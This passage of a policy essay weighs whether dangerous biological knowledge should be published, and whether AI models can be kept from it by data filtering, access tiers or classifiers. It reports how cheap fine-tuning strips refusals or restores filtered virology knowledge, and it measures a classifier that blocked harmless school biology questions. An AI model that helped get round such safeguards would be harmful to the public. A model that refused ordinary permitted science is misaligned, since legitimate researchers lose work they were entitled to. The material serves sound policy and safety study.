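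In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to print the papers' conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. The board's supporters feared that the papers would help somebody start a pandemic. They also doubted that the details would help defenders much, because few countries could analyse samples from birds quickly enough to act, and vaccine makers work from the strains in circulation.

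Those who wanted full publication argued that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for. The experiments had also countered some scientists' view that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. Secrecy looked impractical because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and nobody had a way to give the details to every official who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

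A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The work helped defenders, but only modestly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew partly on it to list genetic changes in H5N1 that deserve attention, and scientists use such lists to judge how worrying a new strain is. When H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024, scientists could check samples for signs that the virus was adapting to mammals. But getting samples was the bigger problem, because many farmers were reluctant to test their cows. The papers also didn't lead directly to a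 new vaccine.

Nobody is known to have misused the papers either. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because very few people both want to cause a pandemic and have the training to use such a paper. On the checklist, the case for publication was much weaker than for an ordinary software flaw, because most attackers could not have made the discovery themselves and the defence it offered was partial and slow. But by the time the board met, the work existed and many people knew about it, so the decision to fund the experiments probably mattered more than the decision to publish the results.

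### Accidents in well-meant research

Dangerous experiments can also cause harm when everyone involved wants to prevent disease. In 1977 a flu strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared and spread around the world, killing 700,000 people by one common estimate. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating naturally would have changed much more by then. If they are right, well-meant research has already caused a catastrophe far deadlier than any bioterrorist attack so far.

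Smaller accidents are better documented. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, caught smallpox and became the last person known to have died of it. The SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004. In 2014 the CDC discovered that one of its own laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where it killed chickens.

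Experts' estimates of the risk from experiments like Fouchier's differ by a factor of millions. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. At the upper figure, ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a 10 per cent chance of starting at least one. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, people could expect a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ mainly because he assumed each safeguard was much more effective. His figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes like the CDC's contaminated sample.

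Accidents weaken the argument that knowledge is safe because most people who study threats want to prevent them. If ten times as many well-meaning scientists handle a dangerous virus, more people might find a vaccine, but more might also drop a vial. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest applying their framework to careless users as well as malicious ones, because publication lets more laboratories repeat the work. Keeping a paper secret doesn't prevent an accident in the laboratory that did the work, which would take better precautions or a decision not to do the experiment. The American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind between 2014 and 2017, and in 2025 it ordered new restrictions.

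### Mirror life

Many of the scientists best placed to create mirror life have asked that nobody create it. In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in Science and a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. One, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had received American public funding to work towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

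The researchers had come to fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune systems identify invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have the same difficulty, so escaped mirror bacteria might spread through the environment permanently. Doctors could perhaps treat some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could use them on every forest and field. The researchers recommended that funders not support attempts to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe.

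Nobody knows whether mirror bacteria could thrive outside a laboratory, since much of the food around them would have the wrong shape. But the checklist gives an unusually clear answer, which is that learning to make them would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers can't get a mirror organism today, and the researchers thought creating one would take specialists at least another decade of expensive work. If scientists don't do that work, a terrorist is very unlikely to do it alone. The defences look poor and would be almost impossible to distribute widely.

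Restraint also seems to sacrifice little. The researchers did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as drugs. Chemists might reasonably worry that funders will miss this distinction. It is also hard to decide where to stop, because better mirror molecules would gradually make a mirror cell easier to build.

The warning was itself a risk because it publicized a potentially terrible weapon. The case for publishing it was evidently that funders and scientists could act on it at once, while nobody could yet build the organism. This is a small-scale version of Joy's relinquishment, and it is much more practical than his original proposal because it covers only one kind of organism, which few people want and nobody can make cheaply.

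### What decides the balance

Opponents of restrictions tend to argue from software, where openness has worked well, while supporters tend to argue from pandemics. Neither example generalizes far. Publishing a coronavirus genome was safe, for example, but publishing a flaw in a power plant's control system may not be if the operator can't repair it for ten years.

Whether new knowledge helps attackers or defenders more depends mostly on whether a defence can reach nearly everyone before attackers can use the knowledge. The defence has to be installed quickly as well as invented quickly, because a fix that takes a week to write and ten years to install still gives attackers ten years to exploit the flaw. If attackers already have the knowledge, secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant, even in biology. If they don't, and no good defence exists, there is a strong case for keeping the knowledge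 secret or never producing it.

Defenders can sometimes act on a warning without the details, for example by replacing their encryption. Researchers can then publish the warning and withhold the details, a compromise that wasn't available for H5N1 because officials wanted the details. For encryption, this works only if a replacement is ready, which is a reason to develop replacements before anyone finds an attack.

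When it is unclear whether publishing something would help attackers or defenders more, the decision should depend on how much harm it could do. A mistaken decision to publish a software flaw usually costs money and can sometimes kill people, but people can repair the software afterwards. Nobody can recall a contagious virus once it has spread, so it is reasonable to demand better evidence before publishing a method for making one.

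A general-purpose AI model is hard to judge in this way because it can help with all these fields at once. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help misuse more often than publishing software flaws does, because AI can exploit habits that people can't easily change. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and a software update can't fix people's trust in a familiar voice. But a model that imitates voices may also find software flaws that a company can fix within days. Unlike a restriction on the whole model, a restriction on particular abilities can take account of that difference.

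## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of AI models

Restricting particular abilities would be much easier if developers could build a model that never had them. Such a model could help a nurse or a chemistry student with almost anything, but would know too little about dangerous viruses to help an attacker. Its developer wouldn't have to block harmless biology questions, and might be able to publish the model's weights.

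Developers usually train a model on nearly everything they can collect, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with more training, called fine-tuning. A few hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the parameters, are often enough. Developers can try to avoid this by filtering, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. Some have cited filtering as a reason they could release weights openly, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

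### An experiment in deliberate ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public experiment with language models. It compared several models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The screening had two stages. In the first, the researchers searched the training documents for key terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further screening. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples read the rest and separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The screening took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

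In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught, about one document in twelve. They preferred losing harmless documents to keeping harmful ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but by less than the best existing methods of suppressing knowledge after training did.

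The researchers found that filtering didn't lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging, but the results don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist, because the researchers excluded virology and medical genetics from the general tests. Those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. People working on vaccines would probably be the first to notice the missing knowledge.

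The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the rival safeguards.

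Ten thousand steps use 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the computing at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, but they think the data would be harder to get. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many lone attackers, but not a government or anyone who could find the material already collected online.

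Filtering failed more plainly when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. The models lacked certain facts but could still use them when given them. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped here, but no combination of safeguards tested withstood both further training and supplied text.

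This matters a great deal now that models can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if its user could find the same information. This is only partly right, because a beginner may not understand a paper they find, and models are especially good at explaining papers.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased what the filtered models knew, perhaps because even false documents made them more familiar with the subject.

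### Attempts to cut more precisely

Removing a whole document also discards harmless text if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, which reduced the unwanted ability more than removing documents did, for the same loss of other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. They still call filtering "a blunt instrument", because their classifier identifies text about a subject, which isn't always the text that gives a model the ability to do harm.

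Other researchers have tried to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model, which developers can delete after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares this method with filtering for a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing only the biology articles left much biology in other articles. Also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science articles took out much useful knowledge. Confining biology to removable parameters gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, and was less affected by mislabeled documents.

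The same approach can produce two models from one round of training, one for the public and one for vetted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with children's stories. With the removable part attached, a model continues a boy's adventure with a spaceship buried in the ground, but without it the model has him find a dancing broomstick. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Virology is much more entangled with the rest of medicine than spaceships are with children's stories, so it will be harder to separate cleanly.

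Nobody has shown publicly how well these methods work in the largest models. Several leading developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Bengio and colleagues list expense, mistakes, and damage to the quality of the remaining data as difficulties of filtering very large datasets.

### What happened to Evo 2

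Specialised biological models are a better test, because their developers know exactly what goes into them. Evo 2 is an openly released model that learned from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms. They did this partly to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*).

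At first the exclusion worked, and Evo 2 performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after other researchers trained it further on some of the missing genomes, its predictions improved, even for human viruses that weren't in the new data. But nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses left in, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore tests Evo 2 both as released and after further training. It also checks the model's internal workings for relevant knowledge that its ordinary answers might not reveal.

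Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of model, one that learns from proteins. They trained versions with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But training the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its lost performance, with $47 to $79 of computing. Most of the data is public, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to assemble it.

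Undoing the filter took more resources for larger models, and might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. However, much of the measured loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions about mutations. They also caution that these scores measure skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to hurt anyone.

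### Restricting the data itself

If retraining a model is very cheap, it makes sense to control the data that people would retrain it on. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five levels of control for this data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost everything in biology | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
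| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species or survive outside a host | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause illness and resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would usually work inside a secure computing system. They would send their programs to the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. English researchers already use health records this way through OpenSAFELY. An independent board would write the rules for both companies and universities. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it.

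Researchers endorsed a general appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, made after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). The framework's five levels are the proposers' own way of carrying out that appeal, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposers, had already asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up targeted controls on biological data (Pannu, 2025). Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

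People who favour open data worry most about outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia author who likes the framework, points out that much of the early research on the coronavirus would probably have fallen into levels 3 and 4. The framework would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew that the virus would cause a pandemic, and a committee would have had to meet and decide whether the outbreak qualified, when even a short delay might have slowed the vaccines.

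The framework's designers could reduce this problem by making the exemption automatic for any new virus found in people. A committee could decide later whether to reimpose the limits. Data from experiments on how to make the virus spread faster could stay restricted.

Routine surveillance also depends on speed. Laboratories often upload the genetic sequences of a new pandemic virus within 24 to 48 hours, and public health agencies use them to track variants as they appear, according to Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement, WHO needs a trustworthy viral database*. Registration at level 1 needn't slow this much if it takes minutes, but American scientists have reason to doubt it would be that quick. Bloomfield and colleagues describe committees that took months to grant access to human genetic data and made decisions that seemed arbitrary, which is why they want deadlines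 and appeals. Some restrictions already exist, since access to American research data ranges from fully public to classified, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

The larger weakness is that the framework covers only new data, so people could still retrain a protein model for $80 with sequences that are already public. The framework would become valuable if laboratories begin to produce large, well-organised records of which changes make a virus more dangerous. Those records may stay scarce longer than computing does, because producing them takes skilled people and expensive experiments. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because one open database abroad would defeat the restrictions.

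The protein study gives some support to keeping the restricted band narrow. In one of the middle-sized models, removing 0.11 per cent of the training data reduced performance on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing 4.8 per cent did. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. Two people worked on both the framework and this study, so independent replication would be useful.

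### How long a capability stays scarce

Filtering one company's model achieves little if people can soon download an equally good, unfiltered one. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues described dual-use abilities becoming widely accessible a few months after their first release. These are rough figures for general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter in virology. If these figures are about right, the adaptation buffer for a new ability may last less than a year.

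A small comparison from September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology*, shows how this affects an ordinary researcher. It put one question about preparing patients' samples to several models, and an expert molecular biologist graded their reports.

| Model | Weights | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 85% | $0.05 |
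| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Refused | About $0.03 |

One question scored by one grader isn't enough to show which model is best, and Opus 5 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. But the refusal didn't keep the information out of reach, since a good answer was available elsewhere for five cents. The open models also consistently answered bede.im's other biology questions without any tampering.

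Models also keep getting cheaper to run. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the same trend held for stronger models, an ability that now needs a trillion parameters would need 10 billion in two years, few enough to run on a good home computer. That is a big assumption, because the best model on the list scored only 52 per cent and some developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Prices for closed models have fallen too. Puri calculates that GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth as much to use as GPT-4 did in early 2023, for similar performance on many tests.

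Distillation shortens the lag further. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The developer gets much of the stronger model's skill without paying for the research behind it. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The six included DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made the two open models in the table. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people who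 knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation copies only what the stronger model outputs, so if a company's classifiers block answers about dangerous viruses, a rival can't collect those answers. But the rival can still copy the model's general skill at reading papers and solving problems, and someone else can add the biology later. General ability is therefore harder to keep from spreading than a particular set of facts.

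### Whether a capable model can work out what it was never taught

A stronger objection to filtering is that a sufficiently intelligent model could deduce the contents of the missing documents from the rest of its training data. If so, filtering would work on today's models but stop working as models became more intelligent.

Whether a model could plausibly work out facts missing from its training data depends on the kind of fact. A good mathematician can rediscover a lost theorem by thinking, but finding out how a particular mutation will change the way a virus spreads takes experiments, because cells and bodies are too complicated to predict by reasoning alone. Bloomfield and colleagues' data framework relies on this, though they admit that some models already predict how well viruses will fare from genetic sequences without experimental measurements. They say they would have to revise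 the framework if models can generalise well enough from limited data.

The best evidence so far goes mostly against the objection that larger models can fill in for themselves what filtering removes. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering mattered more as the models grew, though the objection implies it should matter less. One test scored how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with 1 as a perfect score. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 and the filtered models only 0.071. On other proteins, the two gained the same amount.

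However, filtered models could recover some of the loss by training on permitted material. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model further on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33 per cent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

These models have at most 3 billion parameters and can't reason in words, read a paper or plan an experiment, so they are weak evidence about a model that can do all of these. To test the objection properly, a leading company would have to train one of its largest models twice, with and without the dangerous material, and see how much of that material the filtered model could reconstruct. That would be very expensive, and the company might not want to publish the result.

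Looking up information, or rebuilding what someone has withheld, will often be easier for a capable model than deducing it from nothing. Some developers of biological tools publish a paper but withhold the model, the data or details of the method. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from the limited information available. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on withholding a tool.

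Filtering is least useful in computer security. A program's flaws are in its code, and a model that understands code well enough can find them without having read about them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, most of which were presumably not described in any document a filter could have removed. Removing descriptions of past attacks might make a model somewhat slower to exploit a flaw, but to keep it from finding flaws, developers would have to train a model that was bad at programming, which hardly anyone would want to use.

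## Limiting who may use a capable model

Developers who can't keep dangerous knowledge out of a model can still control who uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government all tried this in 2026. Claude Fable 5 is the most useful case because Anthropic restricted it heavily, explained why, and then loosened the restriction in public.

### How the biology safeguard works

Fable 5's classifier checks both users' requests and the model's replies. Anthropic tells users when the classifier passes their request to a weaker model, and calls the switch a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

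Every classifier misses some dangerous requests and blocks some harmless ones. Making it stricter means it misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic adds a safety margin by blocking requests that are very likely harmless, in case a dangerous one is among them. For Fable 5, it made this margin so wide that it covered most of biology and chemistry.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives two reasons. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company had begun to worry about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. Models had also become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task.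 Gene therapists need this skill, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model first and planned to narrow the block later. Programmers got the model sooner as a result, but the broad block mainly hurt biologists. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason not to wait.

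### What users reported

According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback on any subject. That average includes people writing software or planning a holiday, so it is weak evidence of how often people with questions about biology encountered a fallback. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of the launch version, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them.

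| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about what happens to giraffes when a change in the environment favours the tallest. Opus 4.8, the comparison model, answered all 120 questions. The classifier blocked more school biology than virology, but with so few questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The safer conclusion is that the classifier responded to biology as a subject and hardly distinguished a textbook from a research plan.

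The test used Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model. Other users had similar trouble, and the over-blocking became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Scientists had a more serious complaint. Anthropic had promoted its new models partly for drug discovery, and said that Mythos 5 had made some parts of its own experts' drug design about ten times faster. But the public version sent such work to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned of the rerouting. These reports show that people were annoyed, but nobody has published how many projects the block delayed.

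In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

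The revision therefore helped patients and students a lot but did very little for the scientists most likely to develop a treatment. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't include a catch rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether blocking 85 per cent fewer harmless requests also meant catching fewer harmful ones.

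The arrangement has lasted through two later releases. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that questions about life sciences research and development would still go to Opus models. At the same time, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for researchers with an initial 10,000 seats, but a virologist who subscribed would still have needed separate approval to use the strongest model for virology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, again pairs a public model with strong biology safeguards with a less restricted version for approved organisations.

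### Who can get the less restricted version

Biologists who need more than Fable offers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Members use Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic's other safeguards, including those against cybersecurity misuse, still apply.

The programme was slow to start. At the June launch Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks, but an executive told Axios there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By September the company, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled its first participants, and only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. In November it said it had recently expanded the programme, and it invited organisations with beneficial biomedical projects to apply.

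OpenAI runs a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the company still blocks anything associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with good purposes.

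These conditions favour large, established laboratories. A university in Boston with a biosafety office and a contract can apply to either company. A retired virologist or a two-person start-up will find that harder, and in September a public laboratory in Kenya could not have used Mythos 5.1 at all. Laboratories in poorer countries are often the first to see a new outbreak, so leaving them out harms everyone. Konwinski's objection to private gatekeepers also applies here, although the American government shares the decision.

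It is hard to say how much an excluded laboratory loses. Outside organisations tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked. Anthropic says 10 to 15 per cent is typical for the field, so a laboratory with the model might need to make only a quarter as many designs for each success. But an excluded laboratory can still use Opus, so Opus's results on the same targets would be a fairer baseline than the field's typical rate.

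Verification is also a limited safeguard because it checks who people are and where they work, not what they intend to do. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker was an army biodefence researcher who would probably have qualified for access. Verification can keep out people with no training and give investigators a name and an employer if something goes wrong, which may discourage a scientist with a career to lose. It would do less to stop a government programme whose scientists all have excellent credentials.

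### Ten million users and ten attackers

Even a very accurate classifier blocks far more innocent people than attackers when attackers are rare. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a model has ten million users, and ten of them want to use it to cause a catastrophe. The classifier stops 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else. The last column assumes that the company then cuts wrongful blocks by 85 per cent without missing any more attackers.

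| | Original classifier | After an 85 per cent cut in wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users blocked | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Attackers stopped, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate users blocked per attacker stopped | About 10,500 | About 1,600 |

With the original classifier, only about one in 10,500 blocked users is malicious, so a block is almost worthless as evidence of malice. If the company reported every blocked user to the police, it would accuse 100,000 innocent people to identify nine or ten guilty ones. This is a good reason to respond to a block mildly, such as by answering with a weaker model.

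A defender of the restriction can still argue that it is worthwhile, because wrongly blocking someone does far less harm than letting an attacker through could. Suppose each wrongly blocked person loses $50 worth of time. The total is $5 million, or about $530,000 for each attacker stopped. If a successful attack would kill a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers each stopped attacker's chance of success by more than about one in 19 million. Even if each wrongly blocked person lost $5,000, a reduction of about one in 190,000 would be enough.

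The restriction would have to reduce risk by much more to be worthwhile if it delayed a medicine. If one of the 100,000 blocked users were working on a drug that would save 12,000 lives a year, and the block set it back by a month, 1,000 more people would die. To offset those deaths, the restriction would have to lower each stopped attacker's chance of killing a million people by about one in 9,500.

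So the argument depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed with the model's help, which nobody knows. If none of the ten could have succeeded with that help, stopping them achieved nothing, however terrible the attack they had in mind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes using past cases, expert judgement and forecasting to turn the results of capability tests into estimates of risk. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how seriously to take lone attackers.

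The protection from a restriction also depends on how much more the restricted model would help an attacker than their next best source. A user blocked from Fable 5 can turn to Opus 5 or an open-weight model. Having Opus 5 as a fallback makes the restriction less of a burden on honest users, but it also weakens the protection, because Opus 5 may give a blocked attacker the same help it gives a blocked vaccine researcher if their questions look the same.

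The 1 per cent in the example also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 100,000 of the ten million users are biologists, a classifier that blocks every biologist and nobody else has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, yet it makes the model useless to the entire profession. Fable 5 at launch was close to this. Verified access is valuable mainly because it can let the people who lose most from being blocked use the model, so a programme that admitted even a fifth of those biologists might remove much more than a fifth of the harm.

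### Five ambiguous cases

In September Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It believed that no private company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

| Research | What worried Anthropic | How far the safeguards limited it |
|---|---|---|
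| A grant application to study changes in chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute | The work aimed to make the virus spread better and escape immunity | The classifier blocked the request, but the project later got editorial help |
| Plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The work could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic | The researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models |
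| A grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox disables immune defences | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one | None, and Opus 5 helped draft the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, meant to lead to painkillers and other medicines | Some of the molecules could paralyse people | Very little |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | Very little |

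Anthropic wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking its judgement. It banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use its models, which required no finding about weapons.

Some coverage went further. Engadget's headline described scientists as furthering "biological weapon research". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept the word "possible" but implied that the safeguards had worked better than they did. The safeguards blocked little or nothing in three of the five cases.

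Critics doubted that the cases revealed any weapons work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that all the pathogens were existing threats to public health, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is also weak evidence of weapons work, since the American armed forces fund research on diseases that endanger their troops. Koblentz said it was impossible to tell whether and how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the scientists' publications, funding and institutions, along with other evidence that the country had such a programme.

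The secrecy is harder to interpret. Koblentz acknowledged that hiding one's identity can be a sign of weapons work, but scientists might also do it just to get the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert on AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the tools their American and European colleagues already had. If so, Anthropic's regional ban caused some of the behaviour that made these scientists look suspicious.

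Anthropic did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, and estimated that the bird flu researcher had received mostly clerical help. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. The company concluded that a classifier alone can't separate good from bad intentions in advanced biology, and that the strongest biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. The last two cases support the conclusion about classifiers, because the questions revealed little about intent. They are weaker support for vetting, since several of these researchers were backed by respectable institutions and might have passed a credential check.

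### What the cases imply about people who study threats

Howard, Dyson and others argue that most people who study dangerous things want to prevent harm, and the five cases give no reason to reject this. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Although this sample was chosen because it was suspicious, most of the work appeared to be ordinary civilian science.

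But the cases make the claim less reassuring, because researchers' good intentions don't determine how their employer will use the results. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The bird flu project could also cause an accident, whatever its researchers intend.

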